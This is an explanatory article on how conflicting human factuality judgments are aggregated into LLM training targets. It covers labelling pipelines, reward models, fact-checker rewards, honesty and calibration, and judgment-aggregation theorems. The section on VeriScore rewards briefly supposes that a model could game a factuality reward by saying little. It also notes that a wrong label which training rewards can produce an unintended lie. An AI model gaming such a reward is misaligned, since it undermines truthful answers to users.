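# Turning conflicting human judgments into one truthfulness training target

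## How human judgments become a training target for truthfulness

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to state only what is true, because the text mixes facts with errors, rumour and fiction. Developers therefore train the model further, in stages called post-training, and for much of this they rely on annotators, people whose judgments of answers serve as training or test data. Annotators disagree even about matters of fact, because they find different evidence, read a claim differently or make mistakes. Someone then has to decide what the training procedure will treat as correct, and that decision affects what the model later asserts, hedges or conceals.

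### From the annotators' screen to a stored label

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) described their labelling pipeline in unusual detail. They were building a Japanese benchmark, a fixed set of test items, for fact-checking programs. One of their questions was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and a language model had answered that a call normally incurs a fee. The researchers used another language model to split every answer into atomic claims, each a single proposition that a reader can check without the rest of the answer. The claim about the ambulance fee became one of 1,913 in the finished dataset.

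Three professional annotators judged each claim independently. Each saw the question, the full answer and up to ten web pages, which the researchers had collected beforehand from a list of 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government offices, universities and newspapers. The annotators decided whether this evidence showed the claim to be correct ("Supported"), showed it to be incorrect ("Refuted") or left the matter open ("NotEnoughInfo"), which is a narrower question than whether the claim was true. They judged the claim as of a stated date, which was 15 February 2026 for the ambulance claim. Two further labels covered statements that no evidence could verify, such as opinions, and text too garbled to read as a claim. The annotators also recorded the passage they relied on and whether the claim answered the question directly or only added detail.

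The next step is to apply an aggregation rule, which combines every annotator's judgments into one collective set. In the rule Niwa and colleagues used, "Supported" and "Refuted" take precedence over "NotEnoughInfo", because an annotator who chose either of them had found evidence. A majority decides only when "Supported" and "Refuted" conflict. Suppose two annotators found nothing decisive about the ambulance fee and the third found a page stating that the service is free. The stored label would be "Refuted", whereas a plain majority vote would have stored "NotEnoughInfo". This is sensible if the third annotator simply searched better, but less so if that annotator misread a page that the other two had rightly judged inconclusive.

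The rule settled 98 percent of the factuality labels automatically, and two more annotators discussed the remaining cases. For the ambulance claim, the dataset gives the label "Refuted", the date, and a passage stating that users are not currently charged. The label does not show whether the three annotators agreed immediately or were split.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, a 2026 paper on checking answers against source documents, two annotators first labelled each sentence of an answer. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if fewer than three of those four agreed, another two joined. The researchers then gave the whole answer the strictest label any of its sentences had received, so one contradicted sentence made the answer "unfaithful".

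The Japanese project's process took about nine minutes of work and cost 7.50 US dollars per claim. At that price, few projects can afford to give the aggregation rule more than a handful of judgments per item.

### Three routes from a label to the model's weights

Training changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A label can influence the weights in several ways, the simplest of which is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair a prompt with an answer they approve of and adjust the weights to make each successive piece of that answer more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes using this method as the first step in making InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote many of the example answers, and the training set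 held about 13,000 prompts. Developers would use a factual label to filter or correct such a set, for example by removing an answer that contains the ambulance fee or having an annotator rewrite it. The model then imitates the resulting text, which doesn't show whether the annotators were unanimous unless its wording includes a hedge.

Imitation needs a finished answer to copy. Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, and that is the idea behind the reward model, a model trained on human judgments to score answers, whose scores then steer the training of another model. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt and broke each ranking into pairs. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, the reward model r learns by reducing the quantity

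loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. A gap of 0 corresponds to 50 percent and a gap of 1 to about 73 percent. The last step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a specific text piece by piece, while learning from preferences works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

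This procedure combines people's judgments without an explicit vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that it assumes a single correct reward function, which people's preferences reflect apart from noise, and that with diverse annotators this amounts to an opaque form of aggregation. For example, if 73 percent of labellers prefer the answer that says ambulances are free, the loss on that pair is lowest when that answer scores about 1 higher than the other. The loss function thus turns the split among labellers into a gap between scores, which also reflects whatever else they liked about the answers.

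Splits of this size are common. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. Their rankings also reflected more than truthfulness, because the researchers prioritised helpfulness during training and asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. To make the hidden step of combining judgments visible, Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the same answers, combining their rankings by a stated rule, and training the reward model on the result.

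An automatic fact-checker does the daily work without people, splitting an answer into claims and labelling each one. It is used mainly because it is faster. For *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of model errors, people labelled roughly 350 claims an hour. The researchers estimated that the full dataset would take 100 hours, so they automated the labelling. Annotators on the Japanese project, who had up to ten web pages to inspect per claim, made about twenty judgments an hour.

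A checker's output can serve directly as a reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) the checker is VeriScore, which counts the claims in an answer (T) and those it finds factual (F). A properly formatted answer receives

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B,

where B is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms. An answer with ten claims, eight of them confirmed, scores 8/11, or about 0.73, on the first term. The second term pays for detail, since a model could otherwise keep its error rate low by saying little. An answer with no checkable claims earns nothing from either term, even when "I don't know" would have been the right reply.

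Developers use human judgments again to test whether the automatic checker is reliable. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" ones. Training a model with such a checker would penalise it for a fair number of statements that people accept. The comparison excludes claims on which the two researchers disagreed, so it is least informative about contested facts.

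The Japanese ambulance label belongs to this third route. It helps developers decide which fact-checker is good enough to train a chatbot, but isn't used to train the chatbot directly. A checker that accepts the claim about the ambulance fee loses a point.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes, with the confidence one has. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), a model's output is truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the model's internal beliefs.

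A model might absorb from its training text the mistaken belief that there is a fee for an ambulance in Japan. If it tells a user so, the answer is honest because it matches the model's belief, but it isn't truthful because the belief is false. Developers might then fine-tune the model on approved answers, so that it learns to reply that the call is free. If this changes only that reply, and the model still includes a fee when estimating the cost of an emergency, the reply is truthful but not honest, because it contradicts what the model still believes.

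Claims about a model's beliefs require a way to identify those beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's answer as a belief if the model gives it when nothing pressures it to deceive and the answer fits its replies to related questions. Such a test is not always available, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Ouyang and colleagues gave this as their reason for measuring truthfulness instead of honesty. *Truthful AI* (2021) avoids the difficulty by defining "lies" as falsehoods that are actively selected for, without mentioning belief. Under that definition, a wrong label that training rewards can produce a lie that nobody intended.

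Factual labelling has the same limitation. The annotators of the ambulance claim compared a sentence with web pages and could not see what the model believed. Such labels can reward truthfulness directly, but whether they also make a model more honest depends on whether training changes what the model believes as well as what it says.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If it attaches "90 percent sure" to a hundred claims, about ninety of them are true. Honesty does not guarantee calibration, because a model may report its confidence faithfully and still be wrong far more often than that confidence implies.

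The terms "truthful" and "honest" are not used consistently, so readers should check how each work defines them. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports one definition of honesty that covers both truthfulness and calibration. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls a model "truthful" if it sincerely asserts only what it believes. Most of the works above would call that honesty. The document also calls for calibrated uncertainty even where this is in tension with the positions of official bodies. Labels based on approved government pages will sometimes conflict with that aim.

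### One target per item, or several

Most projects use a single target for each item. Imitation requires a text to copy, pairwise comparison requires a winner, and common test scores require a correct answer to count against. Users may also want one answer, as when someone asking about ambulances wants to know whether to expect a bill. Projects therefore usually produce a hard label, which is a single answer such as "true". A soft label instead gives a distribution over answers, such as 60 percent "true" and 40 percent "false".

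Some projects get to a single target by removing contested cases. *MUCH* found that a "neutral" label caused most of the disagreement between annotators and dropped it, then discarded samples containing claims that two automatic annotators, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, labeled differently. This produces clean data but leaves out the claims where a model most needs guidance.

A project that keeps its contested items has broadly three options. Suppose two annotators mark the ambulance claim "Refuted" and one marks it "Supported".

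- **Vote.** The majority label, "Refuted", becomes the hard label, and the dissent disappears from the target.
- **Estimate a hidden truth.** A latent-truth model assumes one correct answer per item and estimates it together with the annotators' error rates. In the best-known version, which *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) sets out alongside the simpler methods, each annotator has a table of probabilities for choosing each label given the true one. If the lone dissenter is reliable and the other two often reject true claims, the estimate can go against the majority.
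- **Keep the spread.** The project stores the soft label, two thirds "Refuted" and one third "Supported", or keeps all three judgments and uses a learning method that can take them as they are.

The last two options can both produce a number such as 67 percent, but in a latent-truth model it is the probability that the claim is false, while in a vote share it is the percentage of annotators who judged the claim false.

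*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) identifies two common readings of disagreement, which are that annotators hold diverse beliefs and that one true answer exists despite their differences. The ambulance fee fits the second reading, but other claims fit it poorly. For example, the Japanese guidelines cite a claim that the government allocates a "large" budget to scholarships for international students, which nobody can verify without a figure or a standard of comparison. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find soft labels most natural where the correct label is subjective, and connect voting with the search for a ground truth where one exists.

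Claims also constrain one another. An answer may state that the ambulance is free, that the hospital may charge, and that the whole emergency will therefore cost something. If annotators vote on each statement separately, the resulting labels may contradict one another. The choice of option must therefore account for the kind of claim as well as the reliability of the annotators. The question is which option, for which kind of claim, yields a model that says what is true and also says what it believes.

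## Why people disagree about facts, and what can be settled before voting

Voting is the right response to only some disagreements about facts. Clearer wording may end a dispute over what a claim means, and a second look may correct a mistake. Taking these steps before voting leaves fewer disagreements for an aggregation rule to resolve.

### Five causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is a careless mistake. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence stated that little effort was made to convert people in Asia despite the Jesuits' presence, while the second stated that this presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked the second as following from the first, and gave a reason that mentioned a "speaker" who appears in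 neither sentence. When the four annotators reviewed the labels at least a month later, they all rejected this one, including the person who had chosen it.

Ambiguous wording can divide annotators who know the same facts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that Lawson "was first established in 1975". This is true of the Japanese company but not of the brand, which began with an American dairy store in 1939.

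Evidence can also be missing or conflicting. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, had clinicians check health claims from Reddit. One claim was that grapefruit changes how certain epilepsy drugs work, which no clinical trial has examined. For other claims, the studies conflict. A 2011 study found no increase in serious heart problems among adults taking ADHD medication, but newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

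Annotators may agree on what the evidence is but disagree on how much of it a claim needs. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI answers about political news, gives the example of a claim that "most states openly say" the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts can reasonably differ on how many governments must have said so, and how plainly, for the claim to count as true.

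Values matter when a label also rates how serious an error is. A Reddit user asked whether pineapple juice helps with sinus trouble. Joseph and colleagues note that if the user expected relief within days, the claim that it helps is technically false. One expert might call that a minor inaccuracy because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a serious falsehood because it promotes a quick fix that doesn't work.

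*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random from systematic variation. Slips are mostly random, so adding annotators tends to cancel them out. A strict standard of proof is systematic, because a person who applies it today will probably apply it tomorrow. In that case, adding annotators only shows more precisely how common the standard is.

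### How much annotators disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead when one label is very common. Two annotators who each mark 90 percent of claims "true" at random will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

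If the two annotators actually agree on 91 percent of claims, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as fair agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it works with more than two annotators and with missing labels.

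In the last round of the medical study, five clinical experts judged the same five claims. For each claim, they saw ten automatically retrieved abstracts of randomised controlled trials and chose one of six verdicts. Kappa for these verdicts was 0.12, although the experts had spent four hours across the study discussing disagreements and refining the guidelines. They could also give a verdict based on their own clinical knowledge, and kappa for those verdicts was −0.18, which is worse than chance.

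The experts were less divided than these figures suggest. They chose "No Relevant Abstracts" in 20 of the 25 verdicts, and unanimously for three of the five claims. With one label that common, chance alone would produce at least 64 percent agreement, so even a few disagreements on the other two claims push kappa close to zero. Five claims are also too few to estimate reliably how often experts disagree, so the study is better evidence of why they do.

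*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) used a larger sample of 560 claims from AI-generated answers about the news. Four hired annotators and one of the researchers compared each claim with a set of articles and could flag any label they felt unsure about. Alpha was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56 percent of claims that nobody flagged, and 0.38 for the rest. Asking annotators where they are unsure is therefore an easy way to find labels that are likely to be unreliable. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed some to errors and others to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence.

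Experts disagree too. Wilde and colleagues recruited specialists with fact-checking experience, who reached an alpha of only 0.39 on about 300 news claims (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.51). The project's experts reached 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited. The fact-checkers' recorded reasoning showed that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about what had happened.

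People also sometimes change their answers when they judge the same item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their earlier answer 74 percent of the time, while pairs of workers agreed 67 percent of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently. However, none of the four tasks was fact-checking (the closest was judging whether one sentence follows from another), and the researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed about. The specialists who labelled claims for Huang and colleagues were 93 percent consistent after about a month, though they could see several AI programs' verdicts and reasons when they repeated the task.

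Labels show that people disagree but are a poor guide to why. Abercrombie and colleagues compared the two kinds of agreement, but this did not separate ambiguous items from subjective ones as they had hoped. Two trained researchers who sorted the items by hand also agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

### What a project can settle before it votes

**Rewriting the claim.** Adding "in Japan" to the claim about Lawson removes the ambiguity. Wilde and colleagues keep a claim only if it makes sense on its own, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and preserves the meaning of the original answer. The last condition is easy to break. *CommunityFact* (2026), a benchmark built from the user-written corrections known as Community Notes, includes cases where rewriting changed "the highest" to "among the highest". A correction that refutes the original claim may not refute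 the weaker one.

Rewriting can also remove the part of a claim that matters most. One Reddit user thought that her ADHD medication stopped working late in her menstrual cycle, and wrote that certain herbs are "proven" to help regulate the cycle. An annotator could define "regulate" and check whether the herbs help do that. But the experts considered her idea about the medication mistaken, and labeling the rewritten claim "true" would implicitly endorse that idea.

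Annotators who search separately may disagree only because they found different pages, so it helps to give them the same evidence. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators the passage behind the original judgment, all three sets of labels matched on 94 percent of 50 claims. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators who saw the same claims and evidence chose the same main label for 94 percent of 250 items. Where both found the evidence insufficient, however, they agreed on the type of gap only 55 percent of the time. A stated date also helps because it determines whether the newer studies of ADHD medication count.

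The drawback, as in the Japanese project, is that annotators answer a narrower question. Metropolitansky and Larson told them to mark even "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." as lacking evidence if the articles didn't mention it. That instruction is right for testing whether an answer follows its sources. But if developers used the same labels to train a model for truthfulness, they would penalise it for stating a well-known fact.

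Writing down the standard of proof can reduce disagreement. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-generated claims about customer-service conversations, such as why a customer chose a health plan. Two annotators working without guidance reached a kappa of 0.28. The researchers then told them to break each claim into parts and check, in order, the concrete terms, the descriptions, the customer's feelings and preferences, and the relations between the parts. A claim counted as factual only if every part passed. With these instructions, kappa rose to 0.58.

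A written standard also sets the burden of proof. *NewsBench* annotators mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even when the matter is ambiguous. *VeriTrail* annotators treat a claim as supported only if the articles state or strongly imply it. The claim about "most states" could easily be "true" under the first standard and "not fully supported" under the second. Training on the first set of labels would reward a model for asserting claims that nobody has refuted, while training on the second would teach it to withhold claims that lack support.

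Weber-Genzel and colleagues required a one-sentence explanation for every label and later had the annotators judge all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with names removed. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that their own annotators no longer accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that at least two of the three other annotators accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding unpopular labels leaves fewer to disagree about. But on 38 percent of the 500 items, the annotators withdrew every explanation they had given for at least one label, so many of the original disagreements contained plain errors. Some variation remained after the review, with an average of 1.28 accepted labels per item. The items came from a collection known for disagreement, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere.

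Without a "cannot tell" option, annotators have to label a claim true or false even when they are unsure. When new annotators relabeled existing datasets for *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking conversations, they disagreed with the original labels in 26 percent of turns. In 87 percent of those cases, they judged the turn unverifiable although the original dataset treated it as verifiable. The option also matters for training, because labels limited to "true" and "false" can't teach a model when to say that the evidence is insufficient.

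More options also mean more borderline cases. According to *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), annotators may treat the same partly contradictory evidence as a refutation or as insufficient, depending on how strictly they read "sufficient contradiction".

**Adjudicating the rest.** Many projects give the remaining disputes to someone senior or someone outside the original group. For *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which also classifies the disinformation narratives behind climate claims, two researchers who had not been annotators adjudicated the 16.6 percent of claims that needed a decision. Each reviewed the claim alone before discussing it with the other, and they documented their reasons. One post stated that scientists were "still working on the final numbers" for sea level rise. Annotators could read this as neutral reporting or as a hint that the science is unsettled.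 Both adjudicators independently chose the second reading because of the word "final".

### How often a recheck overturns a stored label

Huang and colleagues tested the accuracy of labels in existing datasets. They built a program that checks claims by searching for and reading documents, and compared its verdicts with the labels. People then rechecked cases where the two differed.

ExpertQA is a dataset in which experts wrote questions and labelled sentences from AI answers. Researchers sampled 200 of these sentences, half labelled "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect". The program's verdict differed from the label on 90 of them. The researchers set aside 14 of those as impossible to check, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question, and sampled 30 of the other 76. Experts from the closest available fields labelled these 30 again without seeing the original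 label or the program's verdict. They agreed with the program in 28 cases and with the original label in 2. One of the overturned labels had marked as correct the claim that an in-memory database stores nothing on disk, although many such databases can save data there.

For Factcheck-Bench, a dataset of claims from AI answers, the researchers did the rechecking themselves. The program disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the researchers attributed 32 of these conflicts to the labels or the claims. This doesn't mean all 32 labels were false. For example, they reclassified the claim that China's Olympic success has been "remarkable" as unverifiable because the word is subjective.

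SciFact's labels, which come with sentences from a scientific abstract, did better. Of 29 conflicts, 12 involved evidence that didn't support the stored label. One label marked as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the abstract ruled out a convincing link only for common variants and left open a higher risk from a rare one. In the other 17 conflicts, experts sided with the dataset in 6 and the program in 4, and couldn't resolve 7.

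People rechecked only the labels that the program disputed, so none of these figures is an error rate for a whole dataset. The recheck missed any mistake that the program and the original annotators shared. The ExpertQA reviewers could also use search engines and language models, which may share the program's errors, and the researchers had an interest in their program's success. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a result as high as 28 out of 30, and most users of the dataset would have treated those labels as settled.

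### Whether adjudication only moves the problem

An adjudicator also has their own reading of the claim and standard of proof, so giving them the last word may replace a vote among several people with one person's opinion. In *VeriTrail*, one researcher's label became final for 19 percent of claims. Some of these claims needed articles that only the researcher had seen, and some had no majority, but in others the researchers had concluded that the annotators misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. A second adjudicator may not help much. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate.

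When an adjudicator supports a verdict with a quoted passage and an argument, other people can check the reasoning and point out mistakes, which they can't do with a bare vote of "false". Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that this works. They asked specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from the specialists' own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right. They then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI programs in turn, changing a label only when a program offered the better argument. After the third review, they were right on 90.9 percent.

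In the first review, the specialists kept a correct answer against a wrong program on 13.3 percent of the hidden claims and abandoned one on only 2.8 percent, so they weren't simply copying the programs. Both were wrong on 11.2 percent of the claims, and the review corrected none of those errors. Checking reasons can therefore improve labels only when someone has found the relevant evidence.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about contested claims. The researchers had made 120 of the 143 hidden claims false by inserting an error, so the test mainly measured whether people could find a definite mistake. The medical study covers the harder case. Its experts often accepted one another's explanations as valid but still chose different labels, because they disagreed about how serious an inaccuracy was. The objection therefore fails when disagreement comes from slips, unclear wording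 or overlooked evidence, but it holds when people differ in their values or standards of proof. A senior expert who settles disputes over values or standards of proof is choosing a policy, and the project should describe the decision that way.

### What is left for an aggregation rule

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from ordinary errors that would take too long to track down. A single difficult claim in a research report can take hours to check, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. In such cases, it makes sense to combine several judgments in the hope that their errors cancel out.

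Careful people still disagree about the remaining claims after seeing the same evidence and hearing each other's reasons. Shin and colleagues found 84 of these, alongside 410 claims they could settle. Of the 84, 31 were about a customer's feelings and 53 were about a relation, such as whether someone chose a health plan for its coverage or because of a move. Kappa reached 0.82 only after they left all 84 out of the benchmark. A project that keeps such claims still has to combine their labels. Annotators could agree on what every government has said about the Security Council and still disagree about whether "most states" is accurate. A vote would then count how many of them accept a loose reading of "most".

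## Why majority labels on linked claims can contradict each other

Counting votes on the Security Council claim is simple because the claim stands alone. But many AI answers contain linked claims, where the truth or falsity of one limits whether the others can be true. Majority labels on linked claims can contradict each other even when every annotator reasons without error.

### Three annotators and one clinical trial

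Suppose a language model has summarised a clinical trial, and three annotators judge three claims about it:

- p: "the trial was randomised"
- q: "deaths fell in the treated group"
- c: "the trial was randomised and deaths fell in the treated group"

Claim c is true exactly when p and q are both true. The first annotator accepts all three claims, the second accepts only p and the third accepts only q.

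| | p | q | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | true | true | true |
| Annotator 2 | true | false | false |
| Annotator 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each annotator is consistent, meaning that their three judgments could all be correct together, but at least one of the majority labels must be wrong, whatever happened in the trial. Fine-tuning a model on these labels would train it to say that the trial was randomised and that deaths fell, but to deny that both are true, a combination of views that none of the annotators holds.

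The contradiction arises because different people make up the two majorities. Annotators 1 and 2 support p, annotators 1 and 3 support q, and only annotator 1 supports both. With more claims, there may be no annotator who supports them all. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so each point has two supporters, yet all three employees reject the sacrifice. In the same way, a majority of annotators could accept each part of an AI answer while all of them judge the whole answer wrong.

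### From the courtroom to any set of claims

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager found this problem in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if a valid contract existed and the defendant breached it. Three judges split on these two issues exactly as the annotators split on p and q. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that voting on liability respects the judges' final views, while voting on the issues gives the court a rationale for its ruling.

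Labelling projects face the same choice. They can take votes on the component claims and derive the verdict from the results (premise-based aggregation), which would make c true, or take votes only on the verdict (conclusion-based aggregation), which would make c false. Which method is correct more often is a separate question.

The philosopher Philip Pettit generalised the paradox to any group that bases its conclusions on reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. According to Mongin, Pettit's more important step was to shift attention from the conflict between two methods to the contradiction within the set of claims that the group accepts. This removes the need to decide which claims are premises and which are conclusions, which suits AI answers because a list of extracted claims often doesn't show which ones are reasons for the others.

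### List and Pettit's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that none can if it meets four conditions and the set contains two independent claims, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. The conditions, applied to annotators, are as follows:

- **Every consistent input allowed.** The rule works for any combination of judgments, provided each annotator's own judgments are complete and consistent. The technical name is universal domain.
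- **Annotators treated alike.** If two annotators exchange their full sets of judgments, the collective labels stay the same. This is anonymity.
- **Claims treated alike.** The label of a claim depends only on which annotators accept that claim, and the same pattern of support leads to the same label for every claim. This is systematicity. It combines claim-by-claim independence with the demand for one standard across all claims, including negations.
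- **Complete and consistent output.** For every claim, the group accepts either the claim or its negation, but not both. It also accepts whatever follows logically from the claims it accepts.

Changing the size of the required majority shows how the conditions conflict. If a claim needs support from at least two of the three annotators, the group accepts p, q and "not c", which is the original contradiction. If a claim needs unanimous support, the group accepts neither c nor "not c", so the output is incomplete.

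### The proof

Suppose some rule meets all four conditions. Because it treats annotators alike, a claim's label can depend on how many people accept it but not on who they are. Because it also treats claims alike, two claims with the same number of supporters must both be accepted or both be rejected.

Take a group with an odd number of annotators, n, where n is at least 3. Let the first three judge as in the table and divide any others into pairs. In each pair, one person accepts p, q and c, while the other rejects all three and so accepts "not c". Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to "not c". Each of these three claims therefore has

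2 + (n − 3)/2 = (n + 1)/2

supporters. With five annotators, for example, each has three. The group must accept all three claims or reject all three.

If the group accepts p, q and "not c", it must also accept c, because c follows from p and q. It then accepts both c and "not c". If the group rejects all three, it must accept c, because a complete output has to include either c or "not c". But p follows from c, and the group has rejected p, so this case also ends in a contradiction.

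If half of an even-sized group of annotators accepts p and the other half accepts "not p", the two claims have equal support. The group therefore accepts both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. A project could break such ties by choosing "false", but it would then treat a claim differently from its negation. The argument for odd-sized groups matters more because it shows that the problem doesn't depend on ties.

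### What remains under weaker conditions

Systematicity is the most doubtful condition. Mongin finds little reason to accept it except that many voting rules satisfy it. A project may also have good reason to give some annotators more weight, which violates anonymity. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) surveys later theorems that show how much a project gains by relaxing these two conditions.

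Relaxing anonymity alone helps very little. Pauly and van Hees replaced it with the much weaker requirement that no single person always determines the result, and the impossibility remained. Suppose the first annotator's vote counts as 3 and the other two count as 2 each. Any two annotators still outvote the third, so the labels in the table stay contradictory. If the first annotator's vote counts as 5, the contradiction disappears, but only because that annotator now decides every label.

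A project could also label each claim independently, using a different standard for each, provided that a unanimous judgment always stands. Filmus (2026) notes in *Classification aggregation*, when restating the doctrinal paradox, that only one family of rules then guarantees consistent labels for p, q and c. Under these rules, the project picks a fixed group of annotators and labels a claim "true" if everyone in that group accepts it, and "false" otherwise. If the group contains all three annotators in the example, p, q and c all become "false". These labels are consistent, but they would train a model to deny that the trial was randomised because one of the three annotators doubted it.

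The result is even stricter if annotators also vote on how the claims are linked. Suppose that c is now "the treatment saves lives", and a fourth claim states that c is true exactly when p and q both are. Mongin analyses the corresponding version of the court case, in which the judges also vote on the legal rule. Every claim then leads to every other through a chain of inferences, each of which may use other claims from the set as premises. Nehring and Puppe, and later Dokow and Holzman, proved general theorems about sets with this property. In the court case, a rule can meet claim-by-claim independence, respect unanimity and always produce complete and consistent labels only if one person decides everything.

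With other sets of claims, majority labels never contradict each other. List and Puppe report an exact test for identifying these sets when the group has an odd number of members. A contradiction is minimal if removing any one of its claims would resolve it. Majority labels are always consistent if every minimal contradiction in the set consists of just two claims, and otherwise they can contradict each other.

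Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If majorities accepted two contradictory claims, that member would have accepted both, which a consistent annotator never does. But three majorities may have no member in common, so they can accept three claims that can't all be true. Any two of the claims p, q and "not c" are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. Annotators 1 and 2 accept p, annotators 1 and 3 accept q, and annotators 2 and 3 accept "not c", so each claim has a majority even though no annotator accepts all three.

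### Estimates and graded judgments

Annotators sometimes give a number or a grade instead of "true" or "false". Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that the combined answers can still contradict each other. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). All three agree that GDP equals productivity multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's figures satisfy that equation.

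| | Productivity per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Multiplying the median productivity by the median workforce gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median GDP forecast is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, but the average GDP forecast is about 3,016 billion. Annotators' combined estimates of a trial's number of patients, death rate and number of deaths could conflict in the same way.

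Theorem 1 of Dietrich and List covers any set of questions that allows a minimal contradiction among three or more answers. For such a set, no aggregation rule can meet all six of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual answers.
- Its collective answers are always consistent.
- It treats all annotators alike.
- When the annotators split into two camps, the rule has no built-in preference for either camp's answers. If the camps exchanged answers, the result would change accordingly.
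- The collective answer to each question depends only on the individual answers to that question.
- If an annotator switches to the full set of collective answers, those answers stay the same.

Taking the median of each answer fails only the second condition. Averaging also fails the last one. If half the annotators answer 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15, but it changes if one person switches from 10 to 15. Because averaging breaks the last condition, the theorem allows it to be consistent in some cases. For example, if the agreed equation were a sum instead of a product, the averages would always satisfy it.

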